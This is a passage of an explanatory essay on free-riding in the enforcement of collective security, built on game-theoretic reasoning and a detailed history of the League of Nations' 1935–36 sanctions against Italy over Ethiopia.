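# Free-riding on punishment in collective security, from the League's sanctions on Italy to AI-verified treaties

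## What is collective security, and why is catching a violator not enough?

Collective security is an arrangement in which states promise to act together against any state, including one of their own, that breaks the peace. The League of Nations, which began work in 1920, and the United Nations, which replaced it after the Second World War, were both founded on that promise. Each member gives up using force to settle its own quarrels, and in return it can expect the others to come to its aid, whoever the attacker is.

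An alliance is narrower than collective security, because allies usually have a particular enemy in mind, outside the treaty. In the chapter *Collective security* of *War, Aggression and Self-Defence* (2005), the lawyer Yoram Dinstein calls a treaty of collective self-defence "extroverted" for this reason, and collective security "introverted" because its members are guarding against a future aggressor from among themselves. Dinstein adds that states defend themselves and their allies at their own discretion, whereas collective security works through an authoritative decision by an international body. The League fits that description loosely. Tsagourias and White, in *Collective Security*, describe both its decisions and its actions as decentralised, in contrast to the centralised model of the United Nations.

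The idea is older than either body. Tsagourias and White trace it to the Delphic Amphictyony, a religious association of Greek peoples who swore not to destroy any member city and to take revenge on any member that broke the oath. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a union of European states that would jointly make war on any member that defied its senate. Frederick the Great mocked the plan for lacking "the consent of Europe".

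Some writers now use "collective security" for almost any agreement that makes war less likely, including alliances. The political scientist Stephen Walt argues in *'Collective Security' Is on Life Support* (2025) that collective security in the stricter sense has never existed, for two reasons. First, aggressors may be hard to identify, or states may disagree about who they are. Second, stopping a powerful aggressor is costly and dangerous, so some states will be tempted to leave it to others. Better information could in principle solve the first problem, but it is much less clear that it could solve the second.

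### From a violation to a penalty

Five things have to happen before a violator pays for what it did, and discussions of treaties often run them together:

1. Detection: somebody notices that a forbidden act has taken place.
2. Attribution: somebody establishes which state did it.
3. A finding of guilt: the members, or a body acting for them, judge that the act breaks the treaty.
4. A decision to punish: the members choose a penalty, which may be anything from a trade ban to war.
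5. Execution: governments turn back cargoes, freeze accounts or send troops, and bear the losses that follow.

Verification gets most of the technical attention in arms control, but it does not include the response to a breach. An article from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, cites a UN expert panel that defined verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. The article warns that detecting a breach is not enough without "clear and assured consequences". Nobody can guarantee such consequences. National legal systems have courts and police, but *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019), a study of agreements on weapons of mass destruction, points out that the international system has no supreme body with authority to impose sanctions. States have to work out a new way to enforce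 each treaty.

Finding a violation may not lead to a penalty. Yang (2006), in *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*, examines environmental treaties, where the stakes are lower than in war but enforcement follows the same steps. One example is the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that from 1 January 1996 it would be in breach of its duty to stop production, so they did not have to detect the breach or work out who was responsible. The treaty's committee later found that Russia was also trading in the banned substances. The parties sent aid, asked for more reports and threatened to suspend Russia's privileges, but they never imposed a sanction. Russia closed its last plants for making CFCs, the best known of these chemicals, at the end of 2000, after the five-year delay it had originally requested.

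This case shows that a breach can go unpunished even when there is no doubt it happened. It is an imperfect example of states shirking a duty to punish, because the protocol's procedure favours help over penalties and Russia did comply in the end.

### Iklé's question

In 1960, governments negotiating a ban on nuclear tests were arguing mostly about how to detect a secret one. That year Fred Charles Iklé, who later ran the United States' Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection will probably not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, he wrote that however good the inspectors are, a state will violate an agreement if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our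 reaction".

Iklé's memorandum considers four kinds of consequence that a violator might fear, and *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes how the 1961 article weighed them.

Iklé first considered world opinion and thought little of it, writing that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". He then considered the political reaction of the injured country. He expected economic and political sanctions to have some effect on cautious violators and less on adventurous ones. He also expected sanctions to be hard to keep up, because the injured government may value its long-term policies more than answering a violation that is an accomplished fact.

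The other two kinds are mainly military. The injured country can restore the position that would have existed without the treaty, for instance by resuming its own tests. This is a weak deterrent because a violator gets ahead if it escapes notice and ends up roughly even if it is caught. Iklé summed up the bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Only measures that go beyond restoration, such as a lasting arms build-up against the violator, threaten to leave it worse off than if it had kept its word.

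Those measures also hurt whoever takes them. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice", because the injured side must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Deterrence depends on the violator believing that the other side will accept both.

The argument applies to states that are considering a violation, and many never do. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019) find in *Compliance and Enforcement* that treaties on weapons of mass destruction largely work and that outright violations are rare. They attribute this to several motives besides fear of punishment, including reputation, domestic pressure and habit. Iklé's question is about states that these other motives don't restrain.

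Iklé was also writing about a simpler setting than collective security, one with only two superpowers. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States was the injured party and could hardly leave the response to another country. In a treaty with dozens of members, most of them can leave the response to others.

### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is something that people can enjoy whether or not they helped provide it, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Street lighting and national defence are the usual examples. (Definitions vary; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists eight features that different writers stress.) A peace that holds because aggressors expect punishment is a public good. It protects even a small country that has never contributed a soldier or given up a contract to punish an aggressor.

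Free-riding on such a good takes two forms. First-order free-riding means enjoying the benefits of a rule while breaking it, as a state does when it builds a secret arsenal while its neighbours disarm. Second-order free-riding means keeping the rule but leaving others to punish those who break it. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, studied both among the Turkana, herders in Kenya who go on dangerous cattle raids together. A warrior who hangs back in a raid is a first-order free-rider, and a comrade who fights, sees him hang back and does nothing about it is a second-order one.

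The standard remedy for first-order free-riding is to punish it. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a sovereign strong enough to punish makes it rational for everyone to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this exchanges one free rider problem for another, more tolerable one, because the group must spend resources on policing and punishment. Inside a country, the government can tax its citizens to pay for enforcement, but no authority above states can tax them for the same purpose.

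The philosopher Jon Elster wrote in 1989 that punishment "is almost invariably costly to the punisher", while its benefits spread over all the members: "It is, in fact, a public good" (quoted in Thompson 2009, *The rational enforcement of international law*). Thompson calls the result among states the sanctioners' dilemma, in which all of them would gain if somebody punished the violator, but no single state has an incentive to do it. According to Yang, a state that punishes can lose trade, money, the goodwill of the target and of third countries, and lives if it intervenes by force, and it also risks retaliation by the target.

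A treaty can require its members to punish violators. But a member that fails to punish then commits a breach too, and someone has to bear the burden of punishing that breach.

### Ten states and one sanction

In a simple example, one state breaks the peace, and ten others must each decide whether to join a sanction against it. All ten know for certain what happened and who did it. Each state that joins loses 3, in trade for example, and adds 1 to the security of each of the ten, including itself. If all ten join, each gains 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. If none joins, each gets 0.

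If *m* of the other states join, a state gets *m* + 1 − 3 = *m* − 2 by joining and *m* by staying out.

| Other states that join | Result for a state that joins | Result for a state that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

Joining always leaves a state 2 worse off than staying out, whatever the others do. All ten states can work this out, so none joins and each ends with 0, although each would get 7 if all joined. Game theorists call this structure a multi-party Prisoner's Dilemma. A state does best when it is the only one that stays out (9) and worst when it is the only one that joins (−2).

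A would-be violator can make this calculation too. Let *p* be the chance that the other states catch it, and *F* the harm their punishment would then do to it. A calculating state holds back only if *p* × *F* is larger than its gain from the violation. Better inspection can raise *p* to at most 1. But *F* depends on how many states join in the punishment, and here none does, so *p* × *F* is zero however good the inspectors are.

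The example simplifies by treating the ten states as equals, having them decide only once, and counting each contribution separately. Suppose instead that the sanction works only if all ten take part. A state that expects the other nine to join then gets 7 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows the project will fail without him. Among a thousand people, Hume thought, each would try to leave the burden to the rest.

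A large state whose own gain from a sanction was more than 3 would impose it alone, and the other nine would benefit without contributing. So an aggressor can still be deterred even when most states free-ride. Wolford, Landry and Galambos (2026) model a coalition of one great power and its partners in *Collective Deterrence*, and find that when the great power stands to gain more from a war, both deterrence and the partners' free-riding increase.

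Some states stay out because they see no threat to themselves and may feel that they have nothing to gain from the punishment, which is different from free-riding. In the example, such a state's share of the added security would be 0 rather than 1. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. These states behave the same way as free-riders, but because their reasons differ, the two may need different remedies.

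### If detection were perfect

If detection were perfect, all members would know at once of every violation and who had committed it. Finding a member guilty would be easier, but it would still take judgement. Biological weapons agreements, for instance, permit defensive work and forbid offensive work, and Roberts calls the line between them murky. Even a full record of what a laboratory did might not settle whether its work was defensive or offensive.

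With better evidence, governments would also lose an excuse. Roberts suspects that some of them find it more convenient to argue with the United States about its evidence than to join punitive measures. To the extent that this is true, some apparent detection problems are really reluctance to punish, which better evidence would only expose.

Deciding to punish a violator and carrying out the punishment would be as burdensome as before. The ten states in the example already have perfect detection, and none of them acts. An AI-verified treaty would face the same difficulty unless it also changed who decides on the penalty, who carries it out or who pays for it. The League's response to Italy is close to a test of this, because the invasion in October 1935 was open and the League's members took only days to find Italy guilty.

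## What did the League do after finding Italy guilty in 1935?

On paper, the League's members had very little to decide, because nobody had to propose a penalty or vote for one. Under Article 16 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, a member that went to war in disregard of its promises to seek a peaceful settlement was "ipso facto" (by that very fact) "deemed to have committed an act of war against all other Members". The others undertook to cut off all trade and financial relations with it immediately.

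The rest of the article, printed with notes in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, is looser. The Council, a small body that included the great powers, could only recommend what armed forces each member should contribute. Members promised to support one another economically to "minimise the loss and inconvenience" of the measures. The Council could also expel a violator.

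Article 16 therefore tied the decision to punish to the violation itself, making the decision about as automatic as a treaty can. But each government had to carry out the punishment by stopping its own merchants and banks from dealing with Italy, and the League could not do it for them.

### How the members loosened Article 16

In October 1921 the Assembly, where every member had a vote, approved amendments to Article 16. Under these, the Council would have given an opinion on whether a breach had occurred, recommended a date for sanctions to start, and postponed them for particular members. Governments never completed the ratification, but the Assembly had allowed for a delay by adopting resolutions to serve as "rules for guidance" in the meantime. These were still the guidance in 1935, when a newspaper reprinted them during the Italian crisis (the text is in *Economic Sanctions* on Papers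 Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive).

| | Article 16 | Resolutions of 1921 |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds a breach | Names nobody | Each member decides for itself |
| Legal effect | An act of war against all members | Members may go to war, but need not |
| Start of sanctions | Immediately | On a date the Council recommends |
| Extent | All trade and financial relations | A joint plan for each case, stricter over time if needed |
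| Exemptions | None | Postponement for some members |

Letting each member judge for itself whether a breach had occurred did the most to weaken automatic punishment. A government that wanted to stay out of sanctions could now do so without breaking the Covenant by concluding that there had been no breach, and nobody could overrule it. The same resolution added that members could not neglect their duties under Article 16 without breaking the Covenant, but that bound only governments that had already found a breach.

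The starting date gave both the sanctioning governments and the violator time to prepare. Because members worked out a plan for each case, they would have to bargain over the penalty after the violation, when each could see what it stood to lose.

All states were to be treated alike, and postponement was allowed only if it helped the common plan or minimized the losses of certain members. This rule reflected the fact that a boycott costs some countries far more than others. It also meant that countries without a postponement would carry more of the burden.

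These resolutions did not strictly bind anyone. Giuseppe Motta, the Swiss delegate, conceded this in October 1935 but insisted that the League had no other guide.

### Four days from invasion to verdict

Ethiopia, a League member since 1923, first complained about Italy in December 1934, after troops of the two countries fought at the wells of Walwal, near the border with Italian Somaliland. Through 1935 Italy openly shipped an army to its East African colonies. Baron Aloisi, the Italian delegate, told the Council that these forces were "known to all" and were checked as they passed through the Suez Canal. The minutes appear in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), a collection of League papers published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs.

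On 3 October 1935 the Italian High Commissioner in East Africa announced that he had ordered his troops to cross the Mareb, the river that a 1900 treaty had fixed as the frontier. Italian aircraft bombed the towns of Adowa and Adigrat the same day. Two days later the Council asked a six-member committee to establish what had happened. The committee drew its account largely from Italy's own communiqués.

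The verdict was easy because the Covenant's test was mostly procedural. Article 12 forbade members to go to war until three months after arbitrators, a court or the Council had reported on their dispute. The Council had not yet received its draft report when Italy invaded Ethiopia. So the committee did not have to decide who had been right at Walwal or rule on Italy's complaints about slavery in Ethiopia and raids across the frontier. On 7 October it concluded that Italy had gone to war in disregard of Article 12, and all thirteen Council members outside the dispute agreed.

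Aloisi had received the committee's report only that morning. He asked for one day to consult Rome, and the President of the Council refused. Three days later, Aloisi complained to the Assembly that the League had spent seventeen months on the war between Japan and China without ever discussing sanctions.

The Assembly took up the finding on 9 October. Its President explained that he would not call a vote, because the League needed the assent of each government individually, and that he would count silence as assent. Objecting therefore took a public speech. Besides Italy, three governments made one:

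- Austria said it owed Italy a debt of gratitude for protecting its independence, and warned that sanctions would hurt small states with weak economies.
- Hungary said that losing the Italian market would upset its finances, which it had kept in balance largely through exports to Italy. It added that it had not had time to examine the facts.
- Albania, which spoke on 11 October, cited its alliance with Italy and the importance of their trade.

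None of the three denied that Italy had invaded. Switzerland accepted the finding but declared that it would take part only in economic measures that did not endanger its neutrality.

Other countries had almost nothing at stake. Ecuador's delegate said his country was far from the conflict and had limited interest in the outcome, but he supported applying the Covenant on principle.

### The five proposals

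On 10 October the Assembly recommended that members set up a committee to co-ordinate their measures. Every member except Italy and Ethiopia could send a delegate to this Co-ordination Committee, and a smaller Committee of Eighteen did most of the detailed work. Both committees could only send "proposals" to governments, which decided whether to carry them out.

The Committee of Eighteen spent part of its first meeting, on 11 October, arguing about the 1921 resolutions. Argentina, Poland and Switzerland wanted to use them as the basis for action. Nicolae Titulescu, the Romanian foreign minister, thought the discussion had no practical purpose, and the Canadian delegate urged his colleagues to agree on something that afternoon. The committee put the legal question aside and discussed arms instead.

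By 19 October the Co-ordination Committee had adopted five proposals. Ireland copied them into its own law, and the wording is still available in the Irish Statute Book's *Proposals Adopted by the Co-ordination Committee*.

- Proposal I (11 October): lift any ban on selling arms to Ethiopia, and ban arms sales to Italy, including sales under existing contracts.
- Proposal II (14 October): stop loans, bank credits and share issues for the Italian government and for any public body, company or person in Italian territory.
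- Proposal III (19 October): ban all imports from Italy and its possessions except gold and silver bullion and coin. Goods finished in another country still counted as Italian unless work done there made up at least 25% of their value.
- Proposal IV (19 October): ban exports to Italy of transport animals, rubber, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron, tin, and metals such as nickel, chromium and manganese.
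- Proposal V (19 October): support one another against the losses that these measures would cause.

Proposal III was meant to cut off Italy's export earnings, but it exempted bullion, so Italy could still pay for foreign goods in gold while its reserves lasted. Proposal IV covered only materials whose supply the League's members largely controlled, so it left out oil, coal, iron and steel.

Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* dates the start of the sanctions to 18 November, when bans on imports from Italy and on exports of key materials to it took effect. The League had reached its verdict four days after the invasion, but it took another six weeks to impose the trade sanctions that Article 16 called for "immediately".

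### Who took part

A committee of experts counted the replies that had arrived by the end of January 1936.

| Proposal | Governments accepting | Reported in force |
|---|---|---|
| I. Arms | 52 | 50 |
| II. Loans and credit | 52 | 48 |
| III. Imports from Italy | 50 | 44 |
| IV. Key exports to Italy | 51 | 47 |
| V. Mutual support | 46, and 3 more apparently in principle | No count |

These figures are high for a scheme that no one could force a government to join. But they are based on what governments reported, and having a law in force is weaker evidence of enforcement than turning back a cargo.

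Albania, Austria, Hungary and Paraguay applied none of the sanctions, though Paraguay's membership had ended in February 1935, according to the U.S. State Department. Switzerland applied the bans on arms, credit and key exports but not the ban on Italian imports, which was the costliest for Italy's neighbours. Chile exempted imports under clearing arrangements, in which two countries offset their trade debts against each other.

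Several Latin American governments accepted League proposals but were slow to act on them. Argentina had drafted a bill to ban Italian imports but had not passed it. Uruguay's measures on credit and imports were still before its parliament, and Venezuela, one of the world's two largest oil exporters, had the bans on imports and key exports "under consideration". Guatemala had accepted all the proposals in principle but had not enforced any of them. The 1921 resolutions had called on members to pass the necessary laws in advance so that they could act quickly. Canada already had such a law, a 1919 statute that allowed it to act by government order.

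Governments also sought exceptions. Proposal III expressly covered goods under existing contracts, but on 6 November the Committee of Eighteen set up a body to approve exceptions for government contracts already under way. Countries could still import goods paid for before 19 October, as well as Italian books and newspapers. One government, which the experts did not name, reserved the right to import Italian spare parts for its electrical and textile industries. The experts replied that such exceptions would damage the whole system if they became general.

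The sanctions also had geographic gaps. France and Spain had agreed to apply them in their zones of Morocco but had not settled the details by late January, and the international zone of Tangier applied none. Customs figures showed no great rise in Italian goods entering Morocco in the last quarter of 1935, so this gap may have mattered little. Canada empowered its customs minister to demand certificates of origin for goods from Germany, Austria, Hungary, Switzerland and Albania, to stop Italian goods from being passed off as theirs.

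Countries that joined the sanctions also faced threats from Italy. On 11 November the Italian consul general in Ottawa handed the Canadian government a note that called the import ban "a veritable act of hostility" and warned of Italian counter-measures and lasting shifts in trade. Canada replied that the evidence was not in dispute and that it had to accept the consequences of the League's finding. The Canadian government had already announced that it would not treat its participation as a precedent.

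### The quarrel over compensation

A ban on trade with Italy most hurt the countries that had Italy as a large customer. Under Article 16, League members had promised to support one another against such losses, but the article did not specify how. They had to decide in October 1935, and they quarrelled over it.

The argument came to a head on 18 October in the sub-committee on mutual assistance. The Evening Post's *A Deadlock* (1935), a short dispatch from Geneva, reports that Greece proposed financial compensation for countries that lost money by giving up Italian trade, and that the Soviet Union, Turkey and other states supported this. Titulescu repeated Romania's own demand for compensation.

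Britain's expert, Mr. Wills of the Board of Trade, opposed paying any compensation. He also opposed tariff preferences among League members, which were meant to keep non-members from profiting from the boycott. He proposed instead that members exchange larger import quotas, so that a country shut out of Italy could sell more to other members. Titulescu walked out, "presumably as a protest", the correspondent wrote.

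A payment can match a known loss, and a country receives it whether or not anyone else wants its goods. A larger quota only lets exporters sell more abroad if they can find buyers, and the price may be worse than the one they had in Italy. In the example of the ten states, where joining left a state 2 worse off, a payment of more than 2 to each state that joined would have made joining the better choice. A larger quota might be worth that much or nothing. But somebody has to fund a payment, and the wealthier members would have been the obvious candidates.

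The next day the Co-ordination Committee adopted Proposal V, which followed the British line on most points. Governments would take "appropriate steps" to replace Italian imports with similar goods from countries applying sanctions. They would "be willing" to negotiate buying more from any participating country that had lost sales, and they would help firms that had lost Italian customers find new ones. The proposal kept compensation in money only as a possibility, saying that governments would examine "financial or other measures" to supplement the trade measures if those proved insufficient.

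Two other parts of Proposal V were more definite. The first concerned the most-favoured-nation clause, a common promise in trade treaties to give the partner any concession granted to another country. If a member lowered its tariff on Greek tobacco to make up for Greece's lost sales to Italy, every other country with such a clause could demand the same rate, and the concession would be worth little to Greece. Members that had lost no sales of a product agreed not to demand the lower rate on it. But they could not waive the rights of countries outside the League, and the proposal left existing obligations in place.

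The second targeted League members that stayed out of the sanctions and stood to gain trade from them. Governments would consider reducing their imports from those countries "to an equitable degree". This was the only provision in the five proposals that penalised a member for leaving the punishment to others. South Africa told the League that it would conclude no trade agreements offering tariff concessions or most-favoured-nation treatment to such members. It is less clear whether others went as far. Forty-six governments accepted Proposal V, but it committed them to little that anybody could measure.

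The League gave Ethiopia no financial help either. When the Ethiopian government asked for it, a committee of the Council answered in January 1936 that the convention providing for such help had never come into force.

### Oil

Proposal IV banned League members from selling Italy iron ore, but not iron or steel. On 2 November the Spanish delegate told the Committee of Eighteen that the sacrifice was small for Spain but hard to justify to Spanish traders. The French delegate, Coulondre, answered that League members did not control enough of the world's steel, oil or copper for a ban on those to work. He said the ban on ore would at least force Italy to buy finished steel at a higher price.

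Walter Riddell, the Canadian delegate, then proposed extending the embargo to petroleum, coal, iron and steel. He asked the committee to accept this in principle and to fix a date once enough countries had agreed for the embargo to be effective. In sub-committee two days later, Coulondre said he took the proposal to mean that nothing would happen until the producers outside the League joined. The Soviet, Romanian and Dutch delegates agreed with him.

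Two delegates saw problems with announcing an embargo without a date. Suetens of Belgium pointed out that Italy still had a fair amount of foreign exchange and would buy what it needed at once, so the embargo would have no effect when it came. García Oldini of Chile argued that non-members would take the chance to sell more to Italy. He wanted the League to sound them out before deciding.

The Committee of Eighteen nevertheless adopted the plan on 6 November as Proposal IVA. The embargo would begin "as soon as the conditions necessary to render this extension effective have been realised". The sub-committee had already granted Yugoslavia an exception, letting its mines continue to send some 1,600 wagons of lignite a year to heat homes across the Italian frontier.

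Suetens's worry was well founded. According to later League estimates, Italy bought about 3.8 million tons of oil in 1935, up from nearly 3 million in 1934, and stored about 300,000 tons of it. The threat also raised prices. In Ristuccia's figures, the wholesale index for oil products in Italy rose about 41%, from 85 in June 1935 to 120 in November, though new Italian taxes and a state monopoly on oil imports, both introduced in October, probably account for part of the rise.

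On 2 December, Canada's acting Secretary of State for External Affairs, Ernest Lapointe, told the press that Riddell had expressed only a personal opinion. He said Canada would join economic measures that nearly all the participating countries accepted, but would not take the lead in proposing new ones.

### The Hoare–Laval plan

While sanctions were in force, Britain and France also looked for a settlement. The Co-ordination Committee had welcomed this in November, on the understanding that Italy, Ethiopia and the League would all have to accept the terms. Samuel Hoare, the British foreign secretary, and Pierre Laval, the French prime minister, drew up a plan, and their governments put it to Italy and Ethiopia on 10 December.

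Ethiopia would give Italy the eastern part of Tigre, a northern province that Italian troops had invaded, and territory in the Danakil region and the Ogaden. In return, Ethiopia would receive a port, preferably Assab on the Red Sea, with a strip of land leading to it. Italy would also have exclusive economic rights in a large zone of southern Ethiopia. The zone would legally remain Ethiopian, but advisers under a League scheme would control its administration, and Italy would have the largest share in that work.

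The Ethiopian government declined to reply until the League had discussed the plan in public. On 18 December Ethiopia's representative, Wolde Mariam, asked the Council whether the Covenant allowed the League to beg an aggressor to accept a large part of its victim's territory. Anthony Eden, speaking for Britain, said his government had proposed the terms only to learn what the parties and the League thought of them, and would not pursue them without everyone's agreement.

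The next day the Council thanked the two governments and stated that it did not consider itself called upon to express an opinion, which ended the plan. Hoare resigned over it, and Eden replaced him as foreign secretary.

The Committee of Eighteen still set no date for an oil embargo. On 22 January 1936 it asked experts to study whether one could work. Ristuccia writes that the League abandoned Proposal IVA that month, but the committee's resolution kept the question of oil open.

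### What the oil experts found

The experts came from eleven governments, including several oil producers, and met in Geneva from 3 to 12 February. They were to judge whether an embargo could stop Italy from meeting most of its oil needs, and to leave aside the embargo's wider economic effects.

They estimated that Italy was using about 3.5 million tons of oil a year, including 20,000 to 30,000 tons a month for the war in East Africa. At the end of January, Italy had enough in store for two and a half to three months, and about half a month's supply was on its way by sea. Even if every country stopped selling, an embargo would need three to three and a half months to take full effect.

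Most of the main oil exporters, among them Venezuela, Romania, Iran and the Soviet Union, sat on the Co-ordination Committee, but the United States did not belong to the League. It had supplied an average of only 6.6% of Italy's oil from 1931 to 1934, or roughly 165,000 tons a year, though it supplied nearly half of Italy's lubricating oil. American shipments showed "a very large increase" in the last months of 1935, and the United States had far more oil available for export than Italy was likely to need.

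The experts therefore concluded that an oil embargo would be effective if all members of the Co-ordination Committee imposed it and the United States held its sales to their usual level before 1935. If the members acted alone, they would only make it more difficult and expensive for Italy to buy oil.

Tankers posed the same problem. Italy's own tankers could carry about half the oil it needed, even from ports as distant as those on the Gulf of Mexico. It could hire American or German ships to carry the rest, and the owners could then replace those ships with others chartered from League members. The experts also recommended banning the sale of industrial alcohol and benzol, which Italy could use in place of petrol.

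Eden proposed oil sanctions on 2 March. Ristuccia says fierce opposition in the British and French cabinets blocked the proposal, but also doubts that an embargo could have worked without American help. On 7 March Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which earlier treaties had required it to keep demilitarised, and this gave the two governments a crisis much closer to home. The experts estimated that even a worldwide embargo starting on 2 March would not have taken full effect until June.

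### The open canal

Italy supplied its army in East Africa by sea, and the short route ran through the Suez Canal. The League had legal grounds for considering force, since Article 16 let the Council recommend military contributions and the 1921 resolutions mentioned a naval blockade in support of economic measures. No member proposed either in the Assembly debate of October 1935. Motta noted with approval that nobody except one of the parties had even alluded to force.

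Hoare and Laval had ruled out both a blockade and closing the Suez Canal because they feared war with Italy. Ristuccia quotes the historian Robertson, who reports that the British Admiralty believed closing the canal would by itself bring Italy "to her knees", though this was never tested. Canada announced that it recognised no commitment to military sanctions and could make none without a vote of its parliament.

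### Italy's trade under sanctions

Italy stopped publishing its trade statistics, so the League's experts drew up a questionnaire to reconstruct them from the records of its trading partners. They wanted to know how far Italy's sales had fallen, what it could still buy and how much gold and silver it was sending abroad. The experts also asked for each country's total trade with Italy, but gave no instructions for estimating what sanctions had cost the countries that applied them. The argument over compensation was about those losses, yet governments mostly described them in words. Hungary spoke of its financial balance, and Spain called its lost sales of iron ore one of the smallest sacrifices it was making.

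Ristuccia later found some of the missing Italian figures in archives and unpublished returns. They cover fuel, which was never under embargo.

| | 1935 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal imports (million tonnes) | 13.5 | 8.7 |
| Coal mined in Italy (million tonnes) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Crude oil imports (thousand tonnes) | 220 | 301 |

Coal imports fell by more than a third, although the figures for 1936 include several months after sanctions had ended. The Italian state railways had prepared for this and held 2.9 million tonnes of coal at the start of November 1935, more than two months' supply for the country. Germany, which had left the League, sold Italy 4.7 million tonnes between November and June. Crude oil imports rose, but crude was only a small part of Italy's oil, most of which arrived as fuel oil and other refined products.

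### The end of the sanctions

The war moved too quickly for the League to tighten its sanctions step by step. Many observers had expected it to last more than a year, which would have left enough time. Italy had more than half a million men in the field, with aircraft and poison gas. Early in 1936, Italian forces broke up three large Ethiopian armies in the north, and by the end of March they had defeated the remaining main force at Maychew.

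Emperor Haile Selassie left Addis Ababa on 2 May 1936, and Italian troops entered the city three days later. With Ethiopia occupied, the League decided on 4 July to end the sanctions, and members lifted them on 15 July, just under eight months after the ban on Italian goods began. Britain recognised the annexation of Ethiopia in April 1938.

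## Did the sanctions on Italy fail because of free-riding?

Italy conquered Ethiopia while about fifty governments were applying sanctions against it. Second-order free-riding is one possible reason the sanctions were too weak to stop the conquest. If so, League members wanted Italy punished, but each left the expensive measures to others.

There are three rival explanations. France, and to some extent Britain, did not want to lose Italy as a partner against Germany. Britain feared a war with Italy. And the United States, which could replace any oil that League members withheld, was not a member.

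One way to tell these apart is to ask how a government would have reacted if other countries had offered to stop Italy at their own expense and risk. A free-rider would have welcomed the offer, but a government that wanted Italy as an ally would have objected, because it stood to lose from the punishment no matter who carried it out. In the ten-state example, that government's share of the benefit would be negative, so compensating it for lost trade would not be enough to persuade it to join.

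Fear of war is harder to classify. Fear of retaliation can lead a government to free-ride by letting others take the risk. But a government may also hold back because it expects the others to leave it to fight alone, in which case the others are the free-riders.

### Joining at a cost

Nearly all League members joined the sanctions on Italy, and the costly ban on Italian imports had only slightly fewer participants than the arms ban. The League therefore did not behave like the example of the ten states, in which no state would join.

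Countries that did little business with Italy had little trade to lose by joining the sanctions, so the countries that stood to lose more are a better test of free-riding. Greece and Romania had asked for compensation in October but had not received a firm promise of it. Both still put all four main sanctions into force, as did Yugoslavia.

Some small countries saw the sanctions as protection for themselves. Peru's delegate told the Assembly that the League's legal order was vital to countries "whose sole guarantee of existence is the exclusion of force". Bolivia had recently fought Paraguay, and its delegate said he expected European countries to show the same resolve in an American conflict. Speeches like these required no sacrifice, and Peru's import ban was to cover only goods that left Italy after 20 February. But Bolivia had all four sanctions in force by January.

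The British government had its own reason to take part. In *Collective failure*, a summary of research in Italian, British, League and American archives, Strang (2024) writes that by-elections had convinced the Cabinet it would lose the 1935 general election badly if it did not impose sanctions.

The dispute over compensation looks more like free-riding, because the countries best able to pay were reluctant to do so. In early November, Time's *The League Peace Will Be Made* reported that Britain had not yet ratified Proposal V, on mutual support.

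Britain later agreed to compensate Yugoslavia for its losses. Hansard (1936), the record of Parliament's debates, shows that a speaker in the House of Lords objected on 26 February 1936 that no other country was proposing to help, and asked "why should we be the only Power" to do so. Paying compensation was a contribution to the common effort, and other governments could leave that to Britain too.

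### France and its Italian partner

In early 1935 France was close to an alliance with Italy, which had helped to foil a Nazi coup in Austria the year before. *An Infinite Scorn* (Farrell, 2025), a master's thesis on British and French diplomacy in the crisis, reports that after Laval visited Rome that January, the Italian general staff repeatedly proposed joint plans in case Germany moved against Austria or the Rhineland. The two countries began to share intelligence and agreed to stop spying on each other. Laval put off a full alliance, but he told French military leaders that their position with Italy was excellent.

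Many British politicians also thought of Germany first. Farrell quotes Austen Chamberlain, a former foreign secretary, calling the Ethiopian dispute "a side-issue" in 1936.

The two foreign ministers also seem not to have wanted Mussolini to be badly beaten. The historian Robertson, whom Ristuccia quotes, writes that Hoare and Laval both admired Mussolini and often said that his fall would bring chaos and a communist victory in Italy. Free-riding doesn't explain their fear that sanctions might work too well, because a free-rider hopes that other countries' sanctions will work.

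Hugh Wilson, the American representative in Geneva, recalled hearing "time and again" that sanctions must not drive Italy to desperation. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* cites this as evidence that Britain and France saw no interest in halting the invasion. This is weaker evidence than Robertson's, because a government that wanted Italy to lose could still have feared that a desperate Italy might attack League members.

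France applied all four of the main sanctions, so it did not put Italy's friendship above everything else. It held back most over oil. When the Belgian delegate asked in November 1935 what negotiations the League planned with oil producers outside it, the French delegate, Coulondre, said the matter called for discretion. He proposed only to send them the League's decision and let each member approach them as it saw fit. A government that badly wanted the embargo would probably have pressed for a joint approach to Washington.

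### Who would fight beside the British fleet?

Smith's 1977 dissertation, *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, draws on Cabinet and Foreign Office papers. It argues that Britain reluctantly led the League against Italy and that without Britain there would probably have been no sanctions. But the Cabinet refused to consider anything likely to bring British and Italian forces into conflict.

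British ministers took seriously the possibility of a "mad dog" attack by Italy on Britain alone, particularly if the League added oil to the sanctions. Such a war would have cut the short sea route to Asia, and Farrell notes that the navy expected to need most of its ships there if Japan attacked. The Cabinet learned from its dealings with other governments that fifty countries' votes in Geneva did not mean military support for the British fleet in the Mediterranean.

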